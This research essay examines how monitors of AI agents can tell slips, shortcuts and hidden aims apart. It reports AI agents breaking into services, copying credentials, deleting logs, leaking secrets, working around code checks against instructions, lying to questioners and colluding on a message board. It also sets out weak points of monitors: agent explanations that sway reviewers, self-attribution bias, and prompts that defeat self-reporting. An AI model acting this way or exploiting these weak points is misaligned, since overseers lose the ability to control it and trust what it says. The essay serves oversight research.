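*The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) explains that the requirement covers every severe measure, including those that sound milder but amount to a penalty. Several federal appeals courts had previously required only negligence. The stricter rule makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Careless people lose helpful records about as readily as damaging ones, so a careless loss has a ratio near 1. But someone who destroys a record to keep it from the other side probably knows that it is damaging.

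In the build example, the rule fits the deleted log better than it fits a missing trace, since the agent deleted the log itself. But an action-only monitor can infer little from the deletion under this rule. Before drawing the adverse inference, it would have to establish that the agent meant to hide something, which is what it was trying to find out. The second step is more useful because the company could change the exposed passwords and restrict the agent's access without deciding why the agent acted as it did.

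Proof that an agent falsified its trace would be much stronger evidence of bad intent than a missing trace, because an honest agent has many ordinary reasons for not leaving a trace but very few for rewriting one afterwards.

The first step would often fail for AI developers because it requires a duty to keep the records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. A developer that has no traces to show investigators may not have broken any rule.

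### Who answers for an agent nobody can read

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) object more broadly that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it. They hold that advances in what AI can do must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They start from the run of incidents that came to light in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini hacked several companies.

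Responsibility could disappear in such cases. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. When an agent breaks in, no human may have intended it, because the user asked for a good test result and the developer didn't ask for anything in particular. The agent cannot take the blame either. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI currently has no legal duty to follow the law.

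*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. But many laws depend on what someone knew or meant, so checking whether an agent obeyed them would often require some access to its reasoning. Without that access, the developer can offer the most innocent explanation of whatever the agent did, and nobody can refute it. A monitor that always accepted that explanation would reward developers for making their models' reasoning harder to read.

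On the security view, being stricter with unreadable agents could be worthwhile even if they were no more dangerous than readable ones. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable, and suggests that competition could discourage developers from accepting that loss. If monitors were stricter with unreadable agents, those agents would stop more often and be less useful, so their developers would bear some of the burden of the opacity.

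The pressure may fall on the wrong people, however. A customer whose provider withholds traces would suffer the stoppages but couldn't do anything about the traces except change provider. Accountability also doesn't always require knowledge of intent. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability for injuries just because the path from their agent to the harm was novel or obscure. Courts could hold a careless developer responsible on that basis without learning what the agent was trying to do. O'Keefe and Winter's concern therefore seems strongest where the law depends on intent, as it does for hacking.

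### Stoppages, ignored alarms and accusations

The security view disrupts many harmless runs, even when the monitor's responses are mild. If an agent takes 200 actions per run and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of pausing each harmless action, about 87% of harmless runs will be paused at least once. Under the losses assumed above, pausing is still worthwhile. Over a million actions, the monitor makes 9,999 needless pauses, for a total loss of 9,999 units, and prevents 90 harmful actions that would have caused a loss of 90,000. If it shut the agent down each time instead, the false alarms would cause a loss of about 500,000.

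People sometimes respond severely to evidence that justifies only a mild response. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She was in jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges. The AI's result may have justified some enquiries, but five months in jail required far stronger evidence.

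Reviewers may also stop reading the alarms. If tired reviewers recognise only 17% of the harmful actions that the monitor pauses, as in the earlier example of alert fatigue, the benefit falls from 90,000 to about 15,000, which is only a little more than the cost of the pauses. If they recognise less than about 11%, the monitor does more harm than good.

Some warning systems already produce far more reports than their operators read. FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports of suspicious financial activity, receives about 4 million a year and reads almost none, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. The reports are still useful, since immigration agents alone search the database about a million times a year. Unread flags on AI agents could likewise help investigators after an incident, but they wouldn't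 prevent one.

The most serious objection is that monitors who act as if an agent were guilty can come to believe that it is. The threshold for stepping in has no bearing on what the agent meant. If there is a 0.9% chance that the agent was trying to steal credentials, pausing it is correct, but an incident report that accused it of trying to steal them would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

Even after a serious incident, the worst reading may be mistaken. The security expert Schneier (2026) discusses a technical report on agents that did alarming things during an assessment, including leaving public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents. The report included the exact prompt, and after reading it, Schneier thought the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, like a genie granting a wish too literally. Someone who saw only the list of actions could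 easily have taken them for a conspiracy. O'Keefe and Winter do call the Hugging Face break-in a conspiracy, but its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

Unfounded accusations can also distort the figures used in later decisions. Of the million actions above, 100 are harmful, but the monitor flags 10,089. If the company records every flag as an attempted attack, its apparent base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Anyone who used that figure to judge the next flag would put the chance of harm at nearly 50% instead of 0.9%, and would shut down agents that needed only a brief pause.

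## The case for leaving intent open and gathering more evidence

Both presumptions begin with an assumption about the agent's motive. A monitor can instead judge whether the agent had permission for the action and how much harm the action could do, respond on that basis, and leave the motive open until someone finds evidence that distinguishes between the explanations.

After an incident, a company can restore deleted code and pause the agent without knowing the agent's motive, but it needs the motive to decide what to change afterwards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating AI incidents, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to speed the system up, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should prevent a repeat.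 If the model meant to escape oversight, it would probably get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

### Judging by permission and harm

Auto mode, the monitor in Claude Code, takes roughly this approach. According to Anthropic, it checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and none of those criteria depends on motive. In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the build repair, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode would block this, however good the agent's reasons, because the tokens might belong to a different task.

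Under the permission rules, the user's words determine what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. "Do whatever the build needs and leave things tidy" probably wouldn't cover the credentials file or the log.

So the monitor doesn't need to determine what the agent meant, but it does need to determine what the user meant, which can be just as hard. Auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in the test described earlier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

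Often nobody has written down what an agent is permitted to do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission monitors in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately vague operations tasks. One request was to delete old experiment files. It didn't specify whose, but the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. The monitors approved 54% to 93% of the 143 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. For 132 of those actions, the rule the agent broke was in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands, so no monitor could have known it.

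The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the monitors judge the same actions again. In the table, a hit is a blocked out-of-scope action and a false alarm is a blocked permitted one. The d′ values are calculated from the study's hit and false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | Hits / false alarms, original request | d′ | Hits / false alarms, scope stated | d′ |
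|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% / 42% | −0.2 | 92% / 2% | 3.5 |
| Codex | 8% / 10% | −0.1 | 74–80% / 3% | 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 20% / 29% | −0.3 | 80% / 2% | 2.9 |

With the original requests, the monitors blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, so their verdicts were essentially useless as evidence of whether an action was permitted. A stricter threshold wouldn't have changed that, and stronger models didn't help either. In Codex, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the default. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to give a considered verdict, which the product treats as a block.

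Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. In 384 complete reruns with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. This is strong evidence for writing permissions down, although the sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and users would leave more out.

An action can also exceed an agent's permissions without being very harmful. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's monitor rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. A company that wants its limits to be binding has to tell the monitor that they are.

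### Scoring behaviour against written criteria

A permission check can't catch an agent that stays within its permissions while serving a hidden aim. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* tests monitors meant for that case. "Black-box" monitors are given the user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, but not the agent's reasoning. The paper excludes the reasoning because traces can be missing or unfaithful, training can make them illegible, and future models may not write out their reasoning at all.

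The "constitution" is a written definition of scheming with two conditions. The agent works towards a goal that conflicts with its task, and it deliberately conceals this from its overseers. Neither is enough alone. Real examples are scarce, so the researchers had AI models turn the definition into 2,000 invented agent runs, half of them scheming, by two methods:

- In STRIDE, one model writes a whole fictional run and another rates how realistic it looks. The writer then revises the run until the rating is high enough.
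- In Gloom, one model plays the agent and another plays the computer system it works on. Some of the honest agents have instructions to be clumsy or make mistakes, so a monitor has to tell errors from scheming.

In both cases, a model that knew the secret aim checked that the finished run really contained it.

The researchers used these runs to choose the monitors' instructions, then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents worked in real but isolated computer systems. In half the runs, the agent had a secret side task, such as adding a backdoor to a cloud service, and an automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed it. The monitors chosen by a simple search had partial AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.1. More elaborate tuning mostly didn't improve these scores, because instructions that fixed one kind of mistake tended to cause another.

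Gemini 2.5 Pro performed much better as a monitor when it gave scores from 1 to 10, with a partial AUROC of 0.905, than when it answered yes or no, with a partial AUROC of about 0.27. Part of that gap arises because a yes-or-no monitor has only one threshold, which may be far too lax or too strict. But a score of 5 also records doubt that a yes-or-no answer would lose, and a later reviewer can use that doubt.

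These results are weak evidence about ambiguous actions, though. The definition excludes cases where reasonable judges might disagree about how serious or deliberate the behaviour was. The researchers also discarded the 49% of side-task runs in which the agent didn't complete the side task, because they couldn't tell whether it had tried and failed or ignored the task. An ordinary monitor would have much less information than the researchers, who had assigned the side tasks and so knew what to look for. The monitors also sometimes misclassified scheming as over-helpfulness, which is close to the confusion between a hidden aim and a forbidden shortcut in the build example.

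### Questioning the agent

A monitor that can't tell why an agent did something could ask the agent. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Monitoring*, tried this with five AI models on ten office tasks, such as handling email and bank transfers. In the harmful runs, the experimenters gave the agent a side objective that the user hadn't asked for, such as leaking an access key. After each completed action, the monitor could ask about something specific it had seen, or wait, but it couldn't block or undo anything. Both groups of agents were warned that a monitor might question them, but the comparison group received no questions.

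| Monitor's policy | Harmful runs in which the agent completed the side objective |
|---|---|
| No questions, only the warning | 46.0% |
| General questions about how the work is going | 44.4% |
| Specific questions, when likely to clear up a doubt | 29.3% |
| Specific questions, asked freely | 20.7% |

Persistent questioning seems to matter. Asking a single specific question instead of a general one reduced completion by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. In a separate test where the first question was the same, asking follow-up questions cut completion from 44% to 21%.

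Agents may lie when questioned. In the main experiment, 28–31% of first answers disclosed the side objective. When the instructions permitted deception, only 3–9% did, and judges found verifiable fabrications in 27–30% of the answers they could assess. Questioning still reduced completion of the side objective in that test from 54% to 33%, so it affected what the agents did even though their answers were unreliable.

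Shan and colleagues had other AI models rate how suspicious each run looked, with and without the first exchange. Seeing the monitor's question improved the ratings, perhaps because it pointed to the odd behaviour, but also seeing the agent's answer gave no consistent further improvement. They also cite an earlier experiment in which agents' persuasive explanations misled the monitor that decided whether to allow their actions.

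There is therefore good evidence that questioning deters agents, but much weaker evidence that it reveals what they meant. Even the deterrent effect might not fully carry over, because these agents got their side objectives from the prompt, and an agent with an aim of its own might not drop it so easily. An answer is most useful when somebody can check it, like a claim about what the setup notes say, because a false claim would itself be evidence.

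Questions also slow down honest work. When the monitor asked freely, it questioned 87% of harmless runs, with an average of 9.9 questions per run. Scores on the users' own tasks fell by 8.8 percentage points, though that estimate is uncertain. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. Questioning all 10,000 would lose the equivalent of about 880 finished tasks and cut the chance of one harmful outcome by 25 percentage points. That would be worthwhile only if the outcome were at least as bad as losing about 3,500 tasks. The more selective policy lowered scores by at most 3.3 points, depending on the monitor, which would reduce that threshold to about 2,000 tasks or fewer. For most office work, it makes more sense to question only the runs that another check has flagged.

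### Working out what the agent believed and wanted

Each explanation of the build repair assumes the agent had a certain belief and goal, which together predict what it would probably do next. If the agent got a path wrong, it thought it was opening a settings file, so it would open the right one soon afterwards and never use the passwords. If it was taking a shortcut, it would use the passwords for the build and then stop. If it wanted them for a purpose of its own, it would keep a copy or use them somewhere else. A monitor can compare these predictions with the rest of the run, even without a reasoning trace.

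People infer one another's intentions all the time, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Ahmed and Nafisi's *Agent-ToM* (2026) trains monitors to apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents. Shan and colleagues group *Agent-ToM* with other trained or structured detectors of scheming.

A single run may not contain the behaviour that would separate two explanations. An investigator can then change the situation and run the agent again. *Model Incrimination* proposes two steps: read the reasoning trace for ideas about the cause, then alter the environment to test them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes one such investigation, of the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's task was to add an automatic code check to a software library, but the library was full of old errors that made the check fail. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the check,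 against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. The investigators tested three predictions:

- If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there are fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If it had misunderstood and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.
- If it knew the developer would disapprove, it should try to hide the workaround, for instance by choosing a narrower review of its work after cheating. The investigators saw no sign of this.

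They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, meaning knowingly acting against the user's intent. They were much less sure of the second conclusion, because the model might have suspected a test or been confused by the choice of review, and either could have hidden an intent to conceal.

Re-running a scenario with changes is better evidence than asking the agent why it acted, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. *Why did my model do that?* studied why Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in a test scenario. The model gave many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behaviour the most, although ethics wasn't the motive it had cited most often. UK AISI also varies agents' environments to find the causes of their behaviour, partly because a deletion that looks hostile might come from conflicting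 instructions or a misunderstanding.

The method requires the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were, and even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. It also takes a lot of labour, so investigators could not keep up with a monitor that produces many false alarms. The main difficulty in cases with no reasoning trace is that investigators normally get their first ideas by reading one. If the trace is missing only because nobody switched on the reasoning summaries, investigators could switch them on for the re-run, but the summaries would cover the reasoning in the new run, not the original.

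It's also possible that none of the explanations fits. According to the essay, a model may not have coherent, humanlike motives. One part of it might drive an action while another part represents that action as wrong. The investigators therefore treat a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. By that standard, "the agent takes shortcuts when the work is hard" can be a useful finding whether or not it describes anything like a human intention.

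### Training agents to report themselves

The agent may have information that no outside monitor can recover. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) tried to make agents disclose it. They took runs in which agents had been told to pursue a hidden side task, and inserted a call to a reporting tool beside every action that served it. They then trained models on about 400 pairs of runs, so that reporting became a habit that accompanied covert misbehaviour. They didn't try to make the models more honest or change their goals.

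In 15 new test environments, the share of runs with a successful and undetected attack fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. The models almost never made false reports on harmless runs. If GPT-4.1 still attacked successfully in 56% of runs after the training, it must have reported about nine in ten of those attacks. For an agent trained this way, the absence of a report would reduce the odds of a covert attack by about 90%, as much as a clean result from the excellent monitor in the earlier base-rate example.

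Self-reporting did best where outside monitors struggle. A monitor using GPT-4.1, set to flag 5% of harmless runs, did about as well as self-reporting or better when the agent downloaded malware, which looks bad in any log. Self-reporting tended to do better on tasks such as booking flights, where the agent secretly favoured one expensive airline but every booking looked normal. The monitor gave many successful attacks lower suspicion scores than it gave the typical honest run, so no workable threshold would catch them.

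However, a model can only report what it recognises as covert misbehaviour. An agent that mistyped a path or misread its instructions would have nothing to report. Silence could therefore help monitors distinguish such mistakes from a hidden aim, but self-reporting won't catch accidents. It's less clear whether an agent would report taking a forbidden shortcut, since the training examples all involved hidden side tasks.

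The habit of self-reporting isn't fully robust either. When the researchers used an AI model to search for prompts that would defeat each defence, they found some that sharply reduced the reports. Combining self-reports with an outside monitor held up best, because prompts that defeated one tended not to defeat the other. The trained models also reported themselves in scenarios where they chose on their own to leak confidential information, which is some evidence that the habit extends to misbehaviour nobody asked for. All of the models are old by now, and a much more capable one might suppress the habit more easily.

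### Which check separates which explanations

A check is useful only if two explanations predict different results. In the build repair, five explanations make ten pairs.

| Explanations | Check | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or slip | Ask the user and read the house rules | Permission: they allow both actions. Slip: nobody allowed either. |
| Permission or misreading | Find the exact instruction | Permission: it covers the credentials. Misreading: it is only a vague phrase. |
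| Permission or shortcut | Look for limits on where the agent could work | Permission: an exception covers the file. Shortcut: a clear limit has no exception. |
| Permission or hidden aim | Check where anyone has used the credentials since | Permission: only in the build. Hidden aim: somewhere else too. |
| Slip or misreading | Read the agent's next commands | Slip: it opens the right file and moves on. Misreading: it uses the credentials openly. |
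| Slip or shortcut | See whether the passing build depends on the credentials | Slip: it doesn't. Shortcut: it does. |
| Slip or hidden aim | Restore the log and list what else the agent deleted | Slip: the log went along with unrelated files. Hidden aim: only the log went, and it recorded the file read. |
| Misreading or shortcut | Run the task again with the limit in plain words | Misreading: the agent stays inside the project. Shortcut: it may still go outside. |
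| Misreading or hidden aim | See whether the agent disclosed the deletion | Misreading: it had no reason to leave it out. Hidden aim: it did. |
| Shortcut or hidden aim | Run the task again with an easy, permitted fix available | Shortcut: the agent leaves the credentials alone. Hidden aim: it still opens them. |

Monitors should ask the user first, because asking takes minutes and can distinguish permission from the other four explanations. The question has to be specific because Claude Code users approve nearly every request they see. "Did you tell the agent to use the deployment password?" is likely to get a more reliable answer than "Is this OK?"

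Disclosure is the weakest check in the table. Honest agents often report their work inaccurately, so an agent may fail to mention the deletion out of carelessness, while one with a hidden aim could mention it and give a harmless reason. The log's contents can be evidence against a slip, but they can't distinguish a shortcut from a hidden aim, because an agent would have the same reason to delete an incriminating log in either case. Permission doesn't rule out a hidden aim either, since an agent that was allowed to use the passwords could still copy them.

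Shortcuts and hidden aims are the hardest to tell apart and may need repeated re-runs. Suppose an agent that takes shortcuts would leave the credentials alone in 90% of the easier re-runs, and an agent with a hidden aim would do so in 30%. One re-run in which the agent leaves them alone triples the odds of a shortcut relative to a hidden aim. Five in a row would multiply the odds by 243 if the results were independent, but they might not be, because an agent that recognised one re-run as a test would probably recognise the others.

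### Harm that comes before the evidence

Gathering more evidence takes time, and some harm is immediate. Shan and colleagues describe an agent that sends out meeting agendas and has a side objective of leaking an access key. The monitor questions the agent after it has sent the first agenda to an outsider. The agent gives a misleading answer but sends the second agenda only to the people invited. The question may have prevented another leak, but the key had already leaked. The researchers therefore don't see questioning as a replacement for approval or blocking, especially where a single action could do irreversible harm.

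In the build example, the exposed passwords are easy to change. The deleted log is a bigger problem because the agent destroyed both a record and the evidence of why it deleted that record. A company could avoid this by having its agents' delete commands move files to a holding area for a few weeks, and by saving a copy of the system before each run. Then investigators could read the log and re-run the task.

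Before an agent takes an irreversible action, such as sending data to an outsider, the monitor has to decide whether to block it, using the threshold from the security view. It can block the action and still leave the motive open, but it has to judge on the spot whether the agent had permission. The results from auto mode and from Yang and colleagues suggest that it will often get this wrong unless somebody has written the permission down.

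## Do AI monitors lean towards innocent explanations?

Experiments don't show that AI monitors generally lean towards innocent explanations. Monitors are often too lenient about actions they have just taken themselves, and in one well-documented case, AI reviewers excused misconduct in long transcripts. But in tests that report both hit rates and false alarm rates, many monitors flag too much. The same model can be lenient or strict depending on its instructions, its training and the kind of case.

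Researchers have only recently begun to separate sensitivity from leniency in language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does so for models' decisions about when to act. Most tests of monitors don't report d′ or c, so most of the values below are calculated from published hit and false alarm rates. A positive c means leniency.

### When a model rates its own action

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action was in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, it appeared as something the model had just done, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. The researchers define self-attribution bias as a model rating an action more favourably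 because the conversation implies that the action was its own.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly in four settings:

- Code correctness. A model wrote a patch for a real software bug and rated how likely it was to be correct. The project's own tests showed whether it worked.
- Code security. Comments planted in the code led a model to write an insecure patch. The model then rated the security risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
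- Computer use. Models rated actions in 200 scenarios written in advance, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- Confidential email. An assistant facing replacement could forward company secrets to outsiders, and then rated the risk of what it had done.

Every model showed the bias in at least some settings. In one setting, it made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented the planted instructions. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

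*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, appeared in 2025 and covered ten models and 4,500 samples. After the experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The 2026 experiments found that telling a model who wrote an action has little effect, although the earlier version's comparison of a model's own actions with actions supposedly written by another model suggests otherwise. In a new conversation, "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" typically produced ratings within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the action was in the model's own part of the conversation.

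The researchers kept only insecure patches with a real vulnerability, so that test has no false alarm rate and can't show whether the monitors became more lenient or just worse at judging. The code correctness test had both good and bad patches, and the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. In the bell-curve model, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means d′ drops from about 3.3 to 1.7.

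So the monitor became worse at telling good patches from bad ones, and it became more lenient, because its ratings of faulty patches rose much more than its ratings of correct ones. Suppose a developer set the threshold where the two curves cross in the baseline, which would give 5% misses and 5% false alarms. If only the faulty patches' scores then rose, the same threshold would miss about 46% of them, while the false alarm rate would stay at 5%. The monitor's c would go from 0 to about 0.8.

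A developer could easily miss this. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, generally written by people or other models. When a different model rated the patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the previous-turn and same-turn versions. The monitor would therefore pass the test and then perform much worse on its own work. The researchers think models somehow recognise their own output, but haven't identified the mechanism. Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, however. It also appeared in the computer-use scenarios, where the rating model hadn't written any of the actions.

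When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before rating its code, the bias didn't consistently shrink. Copying the action into a new conversation and asking there does help. Developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation because that is easier to build, and cheaper, since the model has already processed the text.

The bias is a serious problem for coding agents that approve their own work, and it could weaken the self-reports discussed earlier, since an agent that reports itself is also judging its own recent action. The findings are much weaker evidence of bias in a separate monitor that reads another agent's commands in a fresh conversation, because the bias was small in that setup. The tests were also short and simple. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long agent runs, and had few cases in which a model did something extremely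 harmful of its own accord.

### AI analysts who took the agent's side

Separate reviewers can also be too charitable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the break-in at Hugging Face. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search them and write up the important episodes. They found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

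In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request (a proposed code change) in a private Hugging Face repository. The change was malicious, and the agent described it in an innocuous and inaccurate message. The investigators considered the AI analyst's account substantially misleading because it didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

They then asked a second AI analyst to review the episode. It replied that the first analyst may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from "the board". This was the unsanctioned message board where the agents were organising the attack, so the approval came from the agent's accomplices. The second analyst added that the agent might also have had the repository owner's approval, as far as it knew.

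The second opinion therefore made the error worse. It came from another copy of the same model reading the same record, so it was hardly independent.

The case doesn't provide a miss rate because nobody counted how many episodes the analysts described correctly. Some of their errors also had nothing to do with interpreting the agents' actions charitably. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR was concerned that the analysts might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Such exaggeration is more likely from a reviewer who has adopted the agent's point of view than from one who is only lenient.

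One possible reason the analysts did this is that they were related to the agents they were reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others were copies of an internal OpenAI research model. Self-attribution bias seems unlikely to explain much, because most of the transcripts came from that other model and the analysts read them as outside material. But models from one company may share training that gives them similar ideas about what is acceptable. METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack, though the investigators didn't notice any analyst lying. As Khullar and colleagues point out, models that aren't scheming can also fail in ways that look like collusion, so such a failure isn't decisive evidence of scheming.

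Another possibility is that the transcripts were persuasive. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and in them the agents explained their reasons at length. The excuse about the board's approval came directly from these explanations. When Anthropic designed auto mode's monitor, it similarly found that adding the agent's messages and the output of its commands made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. The company thinks this is partly because a shorter record gives the agent's framing less opportunity to influence the verdict.

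The instructions may also have mattered. The analysts had to find and summarise interesting episodes, and a summary of what somebody did can easily turn into a summary of how they saw it. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, so the wording probably explains some of the problem. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model would help test the first explanation, and removing the agents' reasoning would help test the second.

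The analysts could read the agents' raw reasoning, so the case doesn't show how a monitor behaves without it. If that reasoning persuaded the analysts, a monitor that saw only the actions might have judged this pull request more harshly, because it would have seen the stolen credentials and the false description without the excuse.

### Misses and false alarms across 22 models

Measuring leniency takes many cases with known answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test of 3,010 cases, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless responses to the same requests. They tried 22 models as monitors. The cases are of three kinds:

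- Safety and permission violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
- Sycophancy and bias, where a model that can answer a question correctly switches to a wrong answer because a cue in the prompt suggests it.
- Specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing what the task was for. This is the closest to a forbidden shortcut.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two. Llama-3.1-70B was among the strictest, with the third-lowest miss rate and the second-highest false alarm rate. GPT-oss-120b was among the most lenient, with the lowest false alarm rate and one of the highest miss rates.

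The monitors that miss the most misbehaviour are typically more lenient, but they are also much worse at telling misbehaviour from innocent behaviour. On the straight line that the researchers fitted to the 22 models, a monitor that misses 10% of misbehaviour has a false alarm rate of about 45% (d′ = 1.4, c = −0.6), and one that misses 70% has a false alarm rate of about 20% (d′ = 0.3, c = 0.7). If the second monitor differed from the first only in its threshold, its false alarm rate would be below 3%. Individual models vary a lot around the line.

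The study gives exact overall rates for four models under two sets of instructions. One set asks only for a verdict, while the other asks the monitor to quote the evidence for any misbehaviour it reports.

| Monitor | Misses / false alarms, verdict only | d′ | c | Misses / false alarms, with evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 25% / 50% | 0.7 | −0.34 |
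| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 0.8 | −0.12 | 20% / 36% | 1.2 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 1.4 | −0.34 | 7% / 58% | 1.3 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 1.2 | −0.36 | 13% / 53% | 1.1 | −0.60 |

When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o-mini was almost neutral and DeepSeek-V3 was clearly strict. None of the four was lenient overall. In real use, where harm is rare, a monitor that flagged a third or more of harmless cases would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

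The averages combine kinds of case that monitors judged very differently. Qwen3-14B was about equally good at judging sycophancy and safety violations (d′ of 1.1 and 1.0), but it was lenient about sycophancy (c of 0.5) and strict about safety violations (c of −0.6). When asked only for a verdict, all four models were at least slightly lenient about sycophancy. Monitors may let sycophancy pass because it looks like an ordinary wrong answer. They might also be lenient towards an agent whose misconduct resembled a simple mistake.

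On specification gaming, the same instructions made all four monitors strict, with c between −0.1 and −0.8. They flagged 47% to 65% of the harmless responses, and their d′ was only 0.4 to 0.9. Whether or not the model gives in, the prompts in these cases contain a temptation, such as a remark that nobody will check the references. The monitors may have reacted partly to that temptation. If so, a monitor could also suspect an agent just because the agent had an opportunity to cheat.

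These results are only a rough guide to monitoring agents. The cases are mostly answers, code and worked solutions rather than hours of commands, and only some include reasoning. The researchers also mainly chose models cheap enough to run at scale, and far more capable ones are now available.

### Monitors that reject good work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured c directly and found that the five models tested were strict. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had several requirements. The monitor saw customer reviews and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and a review always revealed it.

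The monitors caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations. They also rejected 39% of the good ones when they saw no explanation (c = −0.94), and 60% when they saw a detailed account of how the assistant had checked each requirement (c = −1.59). Sensitivity barely changed, with a d′ of 2.4 without an explanation and 2.7 with the detailed account. Because the hit rates are so close to 100%, the exact values of c depend heavily on a few misses, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

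About 60% of the wrongful rejections happened because the reviews didn't state which restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint. Roughly half of the remaining rejections happened because no review confirmed a requirement, and the monitor treated "not proven" as "wrong". A monitor that applied this rule to the build repair would flag the agent because nothing in the log proved that it had permission.

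Strictness varied widely between models. With unlabelled reviews, the share of good recommendations that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rejected rose from about a quarter to about a third when the account was at its most elaborate, while Qwen3-Next-80B's share rose from 58% to 96%. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for wrongful rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

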